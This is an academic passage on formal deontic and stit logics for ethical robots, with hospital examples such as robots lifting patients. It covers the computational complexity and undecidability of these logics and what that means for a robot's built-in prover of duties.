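*Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) defines what an agent ought to do by an ordering of the agent's options, adapted from the theory of choice under uncertainty. Each world has a value. One option is at least as good as a second if, whatever the other agents do, every outcome of the first is worth at least as much as every outcome of the second. The first option dominates the second if it is at least as good as the second, but the second is not at least as good as the first.

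The lifting case has two versions with different values. A robot lifting alone moves the patient slowly but safely if the bed has a hoist, but she falls if it doesn't.

| | w₁ (both lift) | w₂ (only R1 lifts) | w₃ (only R2 lifts) | w₄ (both wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hoist | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Without a hoist | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With a hoist, R1 does better by lifting, whatever R2 does. The outcome is worth 10 instead of 6 if R2 lifts, and 5 instead of 4 if R2 waits. Lifting dominates waiting, so R1 ought to lift. It does not matter that lifting can lead to 5 and waiting to 6, because those outcomes result from different choices by R2, which R1 does not control.

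Without a hoist, lifting is better if R2 lifts (10 against 0) and waiting is better if R2 waits (4 against 0). Neither option dominates, so R1 has no duty to lift and no duty to wait. But w₁ is the best world, so if the ideal worlds are those with the highest value, it ought to be that R1 sees to it that it lifts. Horty argues that his operator is a better account of what an agent ought to do than this older one. A robot that followed the older "ought" would lift without knowing what R2 would do, and might drop the patient.

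Horty's ought also doesn't settle some choices that many people would find easy. In the earlier choice between a drug that may cure or kill and one that brings partial relief, neither option dominates, so R2 has no duty to give the safe drug. Designers who want caution have to write it into the code.

The exact definition has to allow for agents with infinitely many options. In the form given by *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019), Oᵢp is true when, for every option of i that does not guarantee p, there is another option that

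- dominates it,
- guarantees p, and
- has no option at least as good as itself that fails to guarantee p.

If i has finitely many options, this means that every undominated option guarantees p. Murakami gives an example with infinitely many options, in which an agent can pick any natural number n and the outcome is worth n, so there is no best choice. The agent still ought to pick a number greater than 2, since 3 is better than every smaller number and everything at least as good as 3 is also greater than 2. But the agent is not obligated to pick an even number, because for every even number there is a better odd one.

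### What Murakami proved

Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, axiomatised the simplified version of Horty's semantics on which the hospital example of 2006 rests. Her axioms treat □ and each agent's [i] as S5 operators and each Oᵢ as an operator like SDL's O. Further axioms connect these operators and express independence. For two agents, the independence axiom is

(◇[1]p ∧ ◇[2]q) → ◇([1]p ∧ [2]q),

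where ◇ means "in some world of this moment". If R1 can see to p and R2 can see to q, they can do both at once.

The finite models in her proof of decidability use only the values 0 and 1. A program can decide a formula by listing proofs and finite models in parallel until it finds a proof of the formula or a model that makes the formula false.

Horty used real numbers so that a model could rank second-best and third-best outcomes, but if the values 0 and 1 suffice for every countermodel, those further ranks never affect which formulas are valid. The logic therefore cannot derive what an agent should do when it will not do the best thing. Murakami concludes that this version does not differ essentially from SDL and that the paradoxes of deontic logic recur in it. For example, Chisholm's four sentences about the surgeon lead to a contradiction by the same steps when O₁ replaces O.

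Bringsjord and colleagues added the plus and minus signs in the hospital case as formulas of the theory, not as values in this sense. If the signs were the values of the worlds, keeping life support on would dominate ending it, so R1 could not have the duty that the harsh code J gives it.

Murakami's proof shows that a decision procedure exists, but listing all proofs is hopeless in practice. Lyon and van Berkel (2019), in *Automating Agential Reasoning*, gave a terminating proof search for stit logics with one agent and no duties. Their later procedure, in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, covers several agents and Horty's ought. It tries to build a countermodel world by world, and if every attempt fails, the record of the attempts is a proof. Take the principle that agents can do what they ought to do, Oᵢp → ◇[i]p:

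1. Suppose Oᵢp is true and i has no option that guarantees p.
2. At least one world z is among the best for i.
3. Since i cannot guarantee p, there is a world u in the same cell as z where p is false.
4. If one world of a cell is among the best for i, so is the whole cell. So u is among the best.
5. Oᵢp requires p to be true at u, which contradicts step 3.

For other formulas, the search could go on adding worlds forever. The program therefore checks whether a new world has the same description as an earlier one in the same chain, and if so reuses the earlier world. The same procedure can be used to determine which duties an agent has in a given situation, whether a planned choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together. Its designers concede that such methods may not be the best choice when a decision must be made quickly.

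### The cost of a second agent

Balbiani and colleagues proved that satisfiability in stit logic without operators for duty or time is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more. With one agent, every satisfiable formula has a model whose size grows at most with the square of the formula's length, but with two agents, a short formula can require a very large model.

A formula can do this by numbering the agents' options. Let the letters p₁, …, pₙ spell out a number p in binary, with "true" for 1 and "false" for 0, and let q₁, …, qₙ spell out a number q. Write ⟨1⟩ for "somewhere in this row" and ⟨2⟩ for "somewhere in this column". The formula requires that

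- p is the same throughout each row, and q is the same throughout each column;
- some row has the number 0;
- every row crosses a column with the next number: □⟨1⟩(q = p + 1);
- every column crosses a row with the same number: □⟨2⟩(p = q).

Row 0 then crosses a column numbered 1, which crosses a row numbered 1, which crosses a column numbered 2, and so on up to 2ⁿ − 1. Each robot therefore has at least 2ⁿ options, and since every row meets every column, the model has at least 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ worlds. For n = 20, the formula fits on a page, but the model has more than a trillion worlds.

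Two-agent stit is exactly the product of S5 with itself, and Balbiani and colleagues take the lower bound from Maarten Marx's proof that this product is NEXPTIME-hard. For the upper bound, they show that a satisfiable formula of length m has a model with at most 2ᵐ worlds, however many agents there are. They take any model of the formula and merge the worlds that agree on all its subformulas. Two merged worlds belong to the same cell of agent i if they agree on every subformula that begins with [i]. The merged model preserves independence because, for any choice of one cell per agent, the original model contains a world that lies in all of them, and its merged counterpart lies in all the new cells. Adding more agents therefore does not move the satisfiability problem into a higher complexity class.

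The classes NP and NEXPTIME also apply to the logic with Horty's ought, because duties can be translated away with only a slight increase in formula length. Let b₁ mean "R1 takes one of its best options". Then O₁p amounts to □(b₁ → p), given the premises ◇b₁, since there is at least one best option, and □(b₁ → [1]b₁), since either all of a cell is among the best or none of it is.

Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, prove that individual stit remains decidable even with temporal operators for "next" and "until" and quantification over possible futures, provided that time proceeds in discrete steps.

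### From a product of three logics to three robots

Some things happen only because of what several agents do. At w₁, neither robot alone sees to it that the patient reaches the stretcher, but the two together do. Group stit expresses this with an operator [J], where J is a set of agents. [J]p is true at a world w when p holds in all worlds where every member of J makes the same choice as at w. In the lifting case, the operator [12] holds both robots' choices fixed, which fixes both the row and the column.

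Groups can also have duties that no member has. Even without a hoist, lifting together is worth 10 and each of the other three combinations is worth at most 4. By Horty's method of comparing options, the pair therefore ought to lift, although neither robot has a duty to. If both wait, neither has done anything wrong, but the pair has failed in its duty. An ethical code that covers only individual duties cannot express that failure.

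In *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) prove that satisfiability in group stit is undecidable for three or more agents. They start from the product logic S5ⁿ, whose worlds are lists of n coordinates. With n = 3, a world is a triple (x₁, x₂, x₃), and □₁p is true at a triple when p is true at every triple with the same x₂ and x₃.

If xᵢ stands for agent i's choice, keeping x₂ and x₃ fixed means that R2 and R3 stick to their choices while R1 may do anything. So □₁ means the same as [23], "R2 and R3 together see to it that". Similarly, □₂ means the same as [13], and □₃ the same as [12]. With more agents, □ᵢ means "everyone except i sees to it that".

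A product has exactly one world for each triple, but in a stit model several worlds can share the same choices by all three agents. Herzig and Schwarzentruber therefore add to the translated formula the requirement □([123]p ↔ p) for each of its sentence letters p. Worlds that share all three choices then agree on every such letter, so merging them does not change the truth value of any part of the formula. The merged model is a product, because each combination of three cells contains at least one world by the agents' independence and at most one after merging. Conversely, every product is already a stit model in which each agent chooses a coordinate. The translated formula with its added requirement is therefore satisfiable in group stit exactly when the original is satisfiable in S5³.

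Maddux had proved that S5³ is undecidable. A comparison with first-order logic makes this plausible. A triple is like an assignment of values to three variables, and □₁ works like ∀x₁, so adding a third robot is like adding a third variable. First-order logic is decidable with two variables and undecidable with three, and the same is true of products of two and three copies of S5.

Individual agency avoids this problem because its operators fix too little. With three agents, [1] fixes x₁ and lets the other two coordinates vary, like ∀x₂∀x₃. No individual operator, or sequence of them, fixes two choices while varying only the third. For the same reason, merging worlds produces finite models for individual stit but fails for groups. Two worlds may agree on every part of the formula about what R1 sees to, and every part about what R2 sees to, but differ on what the two see to together. The merged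 model would still put these worlds in the same cell for the pair. No other way of merging worlds can work either, because Ágnes Kurucz found a formula of S5³ with only four sentence letters whose models are all infinite.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber also prove that no finite list of axiom schemes, with modus ponens and necessitation as the rules, yields exactly the valid formulas of group stit for three or more agents. The logic is still semidecidable, since one can write its truth conditions in first-order logic.

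### Small differences between fragments

*STIT is dangerously undecidable* (Schwarzentruber and Semmling, 2014) examines whether the problem also arises for formulas with very little nesting. Its "see-to-it" formulas combine statements of the form [J]p, where p contains no modal operator. Its "can" formulas may also put ◇ in front of a see-to-it formula. Three fragments differ only in where they allow "not". In the table, m stands for "the patient reaches the stretcher" and d for "the door is open".

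| Fragment | Where it allows "not" | Example | Satisfiability, fixed number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| dfSTIT | before ◇, but not before [J] | R1 and R2 cannot see to it that she reaches the stretcher: ¬◇[12]m | NP-complete |
| dfSTIT2 | before [J], but not before ◇ | R1 and R2 can move her without R3 seeing to the door: ◇([12]m ∧ ¬[3]d) | NP-complete |
| boolSTIT | in both places | R1 and R2 cannot move her unless R3 sees to the door: ¬◇([12]m ∧ ¬[3]d) | undecidable |

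The result for dfSTIT comes from earlier work by Lorini and Schwarzentruber, and the other two are new. If the number of agents is not fixed, satisfiability for dfSTIT2 is in Σ₃, a class between NP and PSPACE. Schwarzentruber and Semmling suggest using SAT solvers, programs that test propositional formulas for satisfiability, on the NP-complete fragments. They say that boolSTIT is undecidable for more than three agents and describe the 2008 theorem as having the same condition, but the 2008 proof needs only three agents.

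The undecidable example is an ordinary sentence about teamwork that nests one operator inside another. A code that includes duties is also more likely to need this fragment. None of the three has a deontic operator, and the translation of O₁ relies on □(b₁ → [1]b₁). This is equivalent to ¬◇(b₁ ∧ ¬[1]b₁), which has a negation before both ◇ and [1]. The NP-completeness results therefore do not carry over to codes of duty the way the results for individual stit do.

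### Admitting only some sets of agents as groups

Three robots form seven non-empty groups, but a code may not need to mention all of them. Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that satisfiability is NP-complete if the groups that a formula may mention form a chain in which each group contains the previous one, such as {R1}, {R1, R2}, {R1, R2, R3}. This restriction excludes any formula that mentions both R1 and R2 as individuals.

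Disjoint teams are also manageable. Whatever one team does, another can still take any of its joint options, so each team behaves like a single independent agent and the results for individual stit apply. A code could then have a lifting team and a pharmacy team, as long as it never mentions a member of either team individually. For other families of groups, Herzig and Schwarzentruber conjecture undecidability as soon as a formula may mention three groups that, together with their three pairwise overlaps, make six different sets. The three possible pairs of three robots meet this condition.

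Khaitovich, in *Plan-restricted group STIT logic*, objects that such restrictions do not explain why some sets of agents count as groups and others do not, and that they fix a group's status permanently. He proposes that agents form an active group only when they have a joint intention, such as a plan they have agreed on, and act according to it. When R1 and R2 are not an active group, the formula [12]⊥ is true, where ⊥ is a contradiction. When they are active, [12] has its usual meaning. If a group is active, so are its subgroups. Individual agents remain independent, but groups do not, because some combinations of their members' actions break the plan and so are not actions of the group.

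Khaitovich claims that this logic is decidable and has a finite set of axioms, and he sketches a proof in an extended abstract. But as he defines the logic, it cannot be decidable for three or more agents. His definition allows models where every group is active everywhere. The formula □¬[J]⊥ means that J is active whatever happens, so adding it for every group J restricts the logic to these models and gives ordinary group stit. A program that decided Khaitovich's logic would therefore also decide ordinary group stit, which Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved impossible.

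Giving up the independence of individual agents would restore decidability. The operator [J] would then follow the same rules as distributed knowledge (what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information), and the logic of distributed knowledge is decidable. But one robot's choice could then remove another's options. If R2 did not lift, the logic would no longer guarantee that R2 could have lifted regardless of what R1 did, and that guarantee matters when assigning blame.

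Tying groups to joint intentions creates a moral problem even if someone repairs the definition. Suppose R1 and R2 each give a patient a dose of sedative that is harmless by itself, and the two doses together kill her. Neither robot sees to it that she dies, since each dose alone would have left her alive. In ordinary group stit, the pair sees to it. But if groups need joint intentions and the robots had no joint plan, they were not an active group, so nobody saw to it that she died. Similarly, if both robots wait beside the bed without having agreed on anything, there is no active group to hold to the duty to lift, even though the lack of an agreement may be what went wrong.

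Designers can replace some duties of groups with duties of individuals. For example, a robot might be required to check the chart before it gives a sedative, or to ask for help when it cannot lift a patient alone. These duties can be expressed in the decidable logic of individual agency. But the designers then have to anticipate each way in which individually harmless actions can combine to do harm, whereas a norm about groups would cover them all.

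Limiting the number of options avoids undecidability without excluding any groups. Lyon and van Berkel's procedure has an optional rule that allows each agent at most k options. With this limit, group stit is decidable for any fixed set of agents, because worlds with the same choices and the same true letters satisfy the same formulas. For three robots with at most five options each and a formula with ten letters, a program needs to consider only models with up to 125 × 1,024 = 128,000 worlds. There are finitely many such models, but far too many to check one by one. The limit must also be true of the robots. If R1 has a sixth option that its designers overlooked, the program may report a proof that the team cannot do something it can actually do.

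## How costly the decidable deontic logics are

A program that always halts may still take too long. At a billion rows a second, checking a truth table with 60 letters takes about 37 years. A robot with a tenth of a second to decide could check every row for up to 26 letters at that speed, and a machine a thousand times as fast would add only ten letters.

Some methods decide propositional validity faster than truth tables, but none is known to take polynomial time on every formula, and none exists if P ≠ NP. Every deontic logic discussed below contains propositional logic, so deciding validity in each is coNP-hard. The question is how much harder the deontic operators make the problem.

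### Layers of ideal alternatives

Deciding SDL is PSPACE-complete. Richard Ladner proved the same result for the modal logics K, T and S4 in 1977, according to *Parameterized Modal Satisfiability* (2009), and Hemaspaandra notes in *The Complexity of Poor Man's Logic* that almost the same proof works for SDL.

Hemaspaandra also gives a family of short formulas that need enormous models. With three letters, the formula is

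POOp₁ ∧ POO¬p₁ ∧ O(POp₂ ∧ PO¬p₂) ∧ OO(Pp₃ ∧ P¬p₃).

One ideal alternative of the starting world leads only to worlds where p₁ is true two steps later, and another leads only to worlds where it is false. Each of these alternatives then splits in the same way for p₂, and the next layer splits for p₃. So a model needs at least eight worlds three steps from the start, one for each combination of truth values. With n letters, the formula's length grows with the square of n, but the model needs at least 2ⁿ worlds. For n = 30, the formula has about 1,600 symbols, and any model of it has at least a billion worlds.

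A program can test such a formula without storing the whole model. Given a list of obligations, permissions and plain facts, it first checks that the facts are consistent. Then, for each permission, it tests whether what is permitted can be true together with everything obligatory. If there are no permissions, it tests the obligatory things together, since every world has an ideal alternative. These tests involve less deeply nested formulas, and the program can erase one test before starting the next, so it needs only polynomial memory. The number of tests can still be exponential.

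To show that SDL is as hard as anything in PSPACE, one translates quantified statements about truth values into it. "For every p there is a q such that p ↔ q" becomes

Pp ∧ P¬p ∧ O((p → Op) ∧ (¬p → O¬p)) ∧ OO(p ↔ q).

The two permissions supply an alternative for each value of p. The middle part copies that value to the next layer, where axiom D guarantees at least one world that supplies a value for q. The formula is satisfiable because the quantified statement is true. The statement "There is a q such that for every p, p ↔ q" is false, and its translation is unsatisfiable because q would need a value before the split on p. *On the Complexity of Elementary Modal Logics* (2008) points out that Ladner's tree-shaped models still work after one adds shortcuts between layers. The hardness result therefore covers every logic between K and S4, including SDL.

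A logic that needs large models is not necessarily hard to decide. The billion-world formula contains no "or", and Hemaspaandra proves that satisfiability in SDL takes only polynomial time for formulas built from letters, negated letters, "and", O and P. Such a formula is satisfiable exactly when every pair of its conjuncts is, so a program can decide it by checking the pairs. Without axiom D, the same restricted problem is coNP-complete. A world may then have no alternatives, which makes every obligation true there, so checking pairs is not enough. For example, any two of Op, O¬p and Pq can be true together, but not all three. The fragment without "or" is of little use on a ward, however, because the norm that a dose requires a record, O(m → r), is equivalent to O(¬m ∨ r), which contains an "or".

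### Codes without nested norms

Nesting operators inside one another makes the tree of alternatives tall. *Generalized Modal Satisfiability* (2008) reports a result by Joseph Halpern that satisfiability in K drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete when the depth of nesting has a fixed limit. The same holds for SDL, because a world needs at most one alternative for each occurrence of O or P, and worlds at the edge of the model can serve as their own alternatives. For example, if the code and the question together contain 100 occurrences of O and P, none inside another, a countermodel needs at most 101 worlds. With a fixed limit on nesting, deciding validity is coNP-complete, as in propositional logic.

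The night ward's norms all have this simple form. Norms about norms need nesting, as in "the head nurse may make masks obligatory, and may also leave them optional" (POk ∧ P¬Ok, with k for "everyone wears a mask"). Few codes will need more than two or three levels of nesting, but the bound grows quickly. With 100 occurrences and three levels, it allows about a million worlds.

Satisfiability in S4 remains PSPACE-complete even when nesting is limited. Whatever is necessary in S4 is necessarily necessary, so a single operator applies to all later layers, and a formula with little nesting can still describe a tall tree. Adding the axiom Op → OOp to SDL is likely to cause the same problem.

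### Conditional obligation

As Chisholm's surgeon example showed, SDL is bad at handling duties that arise after a breach, and a two-place operator O(q | p), "q is obligatory given p", does better. The best-known logics with this operator are four systems in a tradition named after Lennart Åqvist. They use the ranking of worlds described earlier, and count a p-world among the best when no other p-world ranks above it. The systems differ in the conditions they place on the ranking.

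| System | Requirement on the ranking | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| E | none | |
| F | if a condition is possible, some world is best among those that meet it | no contradictory duties under a possible condition |
| F+(CM) | "better than" carries over along chains, and above any world that meets a condition but is not best there is a best one | complying with one duty leaves the others in the same context unchanged |
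| G | in addition, any two worlds are comparable | a duty given p survives the news that r, if r is permitted given p |

The gloss on F+(CM) comes from *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023).

Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, proves that deciding theoremhood is coNP-complete for all four. For F this had been an open question, and the best earlier bound was exponentially worse. He takes an arbitrary countermodel and builds a small one out of its worlds. For F, the construction goes as follows:

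1. Keep one world where the formula is false, and one for each conditional obligation that fails. If O(q | p) fails, this is a best p-world without q.
2. Above each of these, put one representative for every condition that some better world met. Otherwise the kept world might now count as best under a condition where it was not best before.
3. The representatives need something above them for the same reason, and a single chain does this for all of them. At the top is a world that is best among those meeting at least one condition. Below it comes a world that is best among those meeting at least one of the remaining conditions, and so on until none is left.

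The number of worlds grows at most with the square of the formula's length, so the countermodel is a short certificate.

These logics avoid the computational complexity of SDL because O(q | p) has the same truth value at every world of a model. Rozplokhas notes this for all four systems, and *A Note on Nesting in Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2017) notes it for G. An obligation inside another obligation is therefore true or false throughout the model, so nesting adds no layers to the model. The drawback is that duties cannot vary between worlds. In Åqvist's systems, the norm about the head nurse and the masks is a contradiction because masks are obligatory either in every world or in none.

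A robot would also have to work without some inferences that these logics block on purpose. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) lists two: inferring Oq from O(q | p) and p, and inferring O(q | p ∧ r) from O(q | p). Blocking the second allows exceptions, such as the borrowed weapon whose owner has gone mad. But suppose R2's code says that a patient in pain ought to get medication, and R2 knows that she is in pain and that the corridor lamp is on. In E, it does not follow that she ought to get medication given both facts. In G it does, but only with the extra premise that the lamp is permitted to be on when a patient is in pain. A designer would need such a premise for every irrelevant fact the robot might notice.

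Membership in coNP does not guarantee a fast program either. Rozplokhas translates his small models into propositional formulas, which SAT solvers can test. For a formula with 50 conditional obligations, his construction for F+(CM) allows up to 2,601 worlds. The translation must encode the ranking's transitivity, which takes one condition for every triple of worlds, or about 17.6 billion. For G, an older construction by Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern takes one world per conditional, so about 51 worlds and 133,000 triples are enough. Fixing the chains of worlds in advance would avoid most of the 17.6 billion conditions, but Rozplokhas reports no running times for any version.

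### Norms as rules from inputs to outputs

In input/output logics, a norm is a pair (A, X), meaning that X is obligatory in situation A. The reasoning task is to decide whether another pair (B, Y) follows from a given set of pairs. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre published the four original systems in 2000. The systems share several rules, including one that says if two things are each obligatory in a situation, so is their conjunction. They differ in whether they allow reasoning by cases and whether they allow outputs to be reused as inputs.

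Suppose a doctor ought to be told if a patient has a fever, and also if the patient has severe pain. R2 can establish only that the patient has one or the other. It then needs reasoning by cases to conclude that the doctor ought to be told, because neither norm applies unless R2 can establish that norm's own condition.

Reusing outputs as inputs brings back the contradiction in the case of Chisholm's surgeon. His three norms are written as pairs, and the input is that he does not operate. The weakest system outputs that he ought to operate and ought not to tell the patient, which is consistent. If outputs can serve as inputs, the duty to operate triggers the duty to tell, which contradicts the duty not to tell.

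According to *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas, 2023), Xin Sun and Livio Robaldo showed in 2017 that the problem is coNP-complete for three of the four systems. For the fourth, which allows reuse but not cases, Sun and Robaldo could show only that the problem lies within the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between P and PSPACE. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas prove that the problem is coNP-complete for this system too, and for four variants that Alexander Bochman developed for reasoning about causes.

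In the simplest case, Bochman's variant with reasoning by cases but no reuse, a certificate that Y does not follow from B consists of only two truth-table rows, one for the actual situation and one for the ideal. B is true in the actual situation, Y is false in the ideal one, and for each norm, either its condition is false in the actual situation or its duty is fulfilled in the ideal one. Without reasoning by cases, a certificate may need several rows for the actual situation, to represent what the robot cannot settle. For 100 norms with 200 letters, the translation into propositional logic then uses about 20,400 letters, compared with about 400 with reasoning by cases. The system without reasoning by cases therefore takes more computation even though it proves less, although both systems are coNP-complete.

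Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also translate all eight logics into K, SDL and closely related logics, using only formulas without nested operators. This agrees with the low complexity of unnested SDL. But in all eight logics, a norm still holds when facts are added to its condition, so they cannot represent the exception about the weapon. The coNP result does not apply to the extensions that researchers have proposed for handling exceptions and conflicts.

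### Norms about courses of action

Dynamic deontic logic describes actions directly. In dynamic logic, [a]p means that p is true after every way of performing a. Actions can be combined into "a, then b", "a or b", and "a repeated any number of times", written a\*. John-Jules Meyer proposed in 1988 that an action a is forbidden when performing it always leads to a violation V, written [a]V. An obligation to do a is a prohibition on doing anything else. This allows norms about sequences, such as "it is forbidden to give a dose and then leave without recording it".

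Satisfiability in propositional dynamic logic is EXPTIME-complete because formulas can express repetition. Without repetition, the problem is in PSPACE. An SDL formula can describe states only as many steps ahead as it has nested operators, whereas [a\*]p covers every state reachable by doing a any number of times. If a designer writes [tick\*] in front of instructions for adding one to a 30-digit binary number, a page of formulas can force a sequence of a billion different states.

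It is widely believed, but unproved, that no algorithm can decide SDL or the dyadic logics in polynomial time. For dynamic logic this is a theorem, because EXPTIME is known to be larger than P.

### Whether more expressive means more costly

If one language contains another and both have the same models, the larger is at least as hard to decide, because it includes every question in the smaller. It need not be much harder. Adding conditional obligation to propositional logic lets it express what a surgeon ought to do after breaking a duty, and the decision problem remains coNP-complete. Adding repetition to dynamic logic, however, moves the decision problem from PSPACE to EXPTIME.

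Åqvist's systems can describe duties after a breach, which SDL cannot, but they lack SDL's ability to describe duties that vary from world to world. So neither language is at least as expressive as the other in the sense defined earlier. Åqvist's systems therefore do not show that a logic can be more expressive than SDL and have lower computational complexity.

Changing a logic's axioms without changing its language can raise or lower the computational complexity of reasoning. Axiom D lowers it for reasoning without "or", as we saw. But limiting each world to at most two ideal alternatives makes the same reasoning PSPACE-complete, according to Hemaspaandra, because a program then has to determine which permissions can share an alternative.

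In his survey of the complexity of ethics, Stenseke concludes that representing moral reasoning in modal logic generally introduces intractability. He cites the PSPACE results for possible-worlds logics, the EXPTIME result for dynamic logic and the undecidability of a fragment of stit. His conclusion is correct if "tractable" means polynomial time, but for many codes the modality does not cause the intractability. An unnested SDL code, or a set of conditional obligations in Åqvist's G, is in the same complexity class as a propositional code, so replacing the deontic operators with "and", "or" and "not" would not make it tractable. Stenseke adds that such results can guide the choice of a formal system, and that engineers verify programs with dynamic logic even though it is EXPTIME-complete.

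### Three algorithms in a simulated environment

Other researchers have compared ethical theories instead of logics. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that hedonism takes less computation than consequentialism or deontology, which he placed in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, contrast this with a 2020 analysis by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in which two forms of deontology take linear time and utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. Such results depend heavily on how one turns a theory into a computational problem. Checking each step of a plan against a list of forbidden acts takes a single pass through the plan, whereas a utilitarian has to know whether some other plan would have ended better.

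Stenseke and Balkenius ran an experiment of their own. They simulated an environment with ten situations, each with a set of possible actions, and gave every action a random whole number between −40 and +40 as the value of its consequences. The agents did not know these values at first. Three algorithms each made 300 decisions:

- *ConsExplore* tries every action in a situation, then compares all the recorded values each time the situation recurs and picks the best.
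- *ConsExploit* repeats an action it knows to have a positive value, and otherwise tries a new one.
- *ConsExploreDeo* explores like ConsExplore, but saves the best action as a rule of the form "in this situation, do that" and follows the rule from then on.

The computation for each decision was measured by the number of steps the algorithm performed. ConsExplore, ConsExploit and ConsExploreDeo all began to settle after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but reached satisfactory values instead of the best ones. ConsExploreDeo reached the best values with a twentieth of ConsExplore's resources.

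Saved rules help because situations repeat. With 300 decisions and ten situations, each situation comes up about 30 times, and a saved rule would not help if each came up only once. The agents also learn by trial and error, in a way no hospital could allow. ConsExplore and ConsExploreDeo try every action, however harmful, and ConsExploit may try several harmful ones before it finds one with a positive value. Even for ConsExplore, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of actions, so the experiment compares fast algorithms and does not test how any of them would cope with an intractable problem. None of the three derives anything from a code. Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that real environments are far more complex, and that the computation for the ethical part may be trivial next to that for sensors or training.

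### How often the hard cases occur

The complexity classes above describe worst cases, and a designer may doubt that a hospital will ever meet one. SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with more than a million letters, although satisfiability is NP-complete. Hector Levesque had insisted on worst cases in 1985, but in 1992 he, David Mitchell and Bart Selman showed that most random formulas are easy. They generated formulas as lists of clauses with three letters each, and found the hard ones concentrated where there were about 4.3 clauses per letter.

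A robot that must prove its actions permissible has to wait when a query is slow, and may miss a duty. Suppose one query in a million takes too long and a robot makes 10,000 queries a day. A single robot then fails about once in 100 days, but a fleet of 1,000 fails about ten times a day. A hospital might accept that rate, as it accepts that pumps and motors sometimes break, but it would need to know the rate, and it could not guarantee that the robots always do their duty in time.

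Failures of this kind may also be more common in emergencies, because the hardest queries leave many facts open and involve many norms at once, as emergencies tend to do. A failure rate measured on routine shifts could therefore be far too low for emergencies, where failures matter most.

There is very little evidence about typical cases in deontic logic. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas reduce their logics to propositional satisfiability because good solvers exist, but neither they nor Rozplokhas in his later paper report running times. SAT solvers work well on circuit designs, but this doesn't show how they would perform on translated ethical codes, which may have a quite different structure. Random formulas are no substitute for real codes, because people don't write norms at random. Stenseke and Balkenius remark that machine ethics has no general or domain-specific benchmarks for comparing systems.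 Estimating how often a robot's prover would answer too late would require the codes of actual wards and a record of the questions that came up there, including on the most difficult nights.

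## What no built-in decision procedure can guarantee

For a decidable logic there is a program that answers every question correctly, although perhaps too late. Quantified SDL, many combined modal logics and the logic of group agency for three or more robots do not allow even that. The following argument gives the consequence for a robot's built-in prover:

1. In the robot's logic, what follows from an ethical code is undecidable. No procedure halts with the right yes or no for every code and every formula.
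2. A procedure that was sound, complete and always halting would do exactly that. It would say yes to everything that follows and to nothing else. Since it always halts, any other outcome would amount to a no.
3. The robot's prover, together with the software that decides when to stop it, is a procedure.
4. Therefore the robot's prover is unsound, or incomplete, or runs forever on some questions.

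The first premise is a theorem for each of the logics just mentioned, and the second follows from the definitions. The third relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step method can. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that present-day physics supports the thesis for every physical device. For example, quantum computers solve some problems faster, but a Turing machine could eventually compute anything they can.

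Learning and chance don't remove this limit. A robot that learns is still running a program, with its experience as part of the input. If a program that tossed coins gave the right answer to every question with probability above one half, an ordinary program could find the same answers without chance. For each question, it would work through the possible sequences of tosses until one answer had more than half the probability.

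Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, list the corresponding failures for programs that try to predict whether other programs halt. Each such program fails in infinitely many cases, by wrongly predicting halting, wrongly predicting running forever, or giving no answer.

The argument doesn't determine which property to give up. The 2006 proposal depends on soundness, and a robot with a deadline can't let its prover run forever. So in practice, its prover will be sound and always halt, but it will miss some proofs.

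### Conditions, time limits and missed theorems

A robot can't avoid the problem by asking only simple questions, such as whether it may open a door. Suppose its code contains the norm φ → Pa, "if φ, then a is permitted", where the letter a occurs neither in φ nor in the rest of the code. Then Pa follows from the code exactly when φ follows from the rest of the code.

If φ follows from the rest of the code, modus ponens gives Pa. If it does not, some model has a world where the rest of the code is true and φ is false. Making a false at every world of that model changes neither φ nor the rest of the code. At that world, the new norm φ → Pa is true because φ is false, but Pa is false, so Pa does not follow. If the code contains only this norm, Pa follows exactly when φ is valid. Deciding the status of a single action can therefore be as hard as deciding the validity of any formula in the language.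 The same holds for φ → Oa, and for φ → Fa if a is true everywhere instead.

In a semidecidable but undecidable logic, such as quantified SDL, no computable time limit, such as 2ⁿ steps for a query of n symbols, is long enough for a sound and complete search to prove every provable query. If one were, a program could compute the limit, run the search for that many steps, and answer no if it had found no proof by then. That program would decide the logic, which is impossible. For queries of at most 1,000 symbols, some limit is long enough, because only finitely many of them are provable and the search takes a finite time to prove each one. But no program can calculate a sufficient limit for every query length. In a decidable logic, a program can, although the limit may be astronomically large.

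It also follows that every sound procedure that always halts misses infinitely many theorems. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of them to check first would produce a procedure that is sound, complete and always halts, which is impossible. For the same reason, every complete procedure that always halts accepts infinitely many formulas that are not theorems.

Any sound, always-halting procedure can be improved by adding a theorem it misses, so there is no best one. In a semidecidable logic, a program can find such a theorem by generating theorems and running the procedure on each until the procedure fails to recognise one. Adding single theorems this way would do little for a hospital, because they may not concern patients. We also can't infer how many theorems a prover would miss in a year on a ward from the fact that it misses infinitely many overall.

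### Proved permission and missing prohibitions

In SDL, proving that an action is permitted means proving that it is not forbidden, which is different from failing to prove that it is forbidden. Under a consistent code, Pa follows, Fa follows, or neither does, as with the lamp in the corridor of the night ward. A robot that has found no proof of Fa could be in any of these three cases, because a proof may exist that it has not found.

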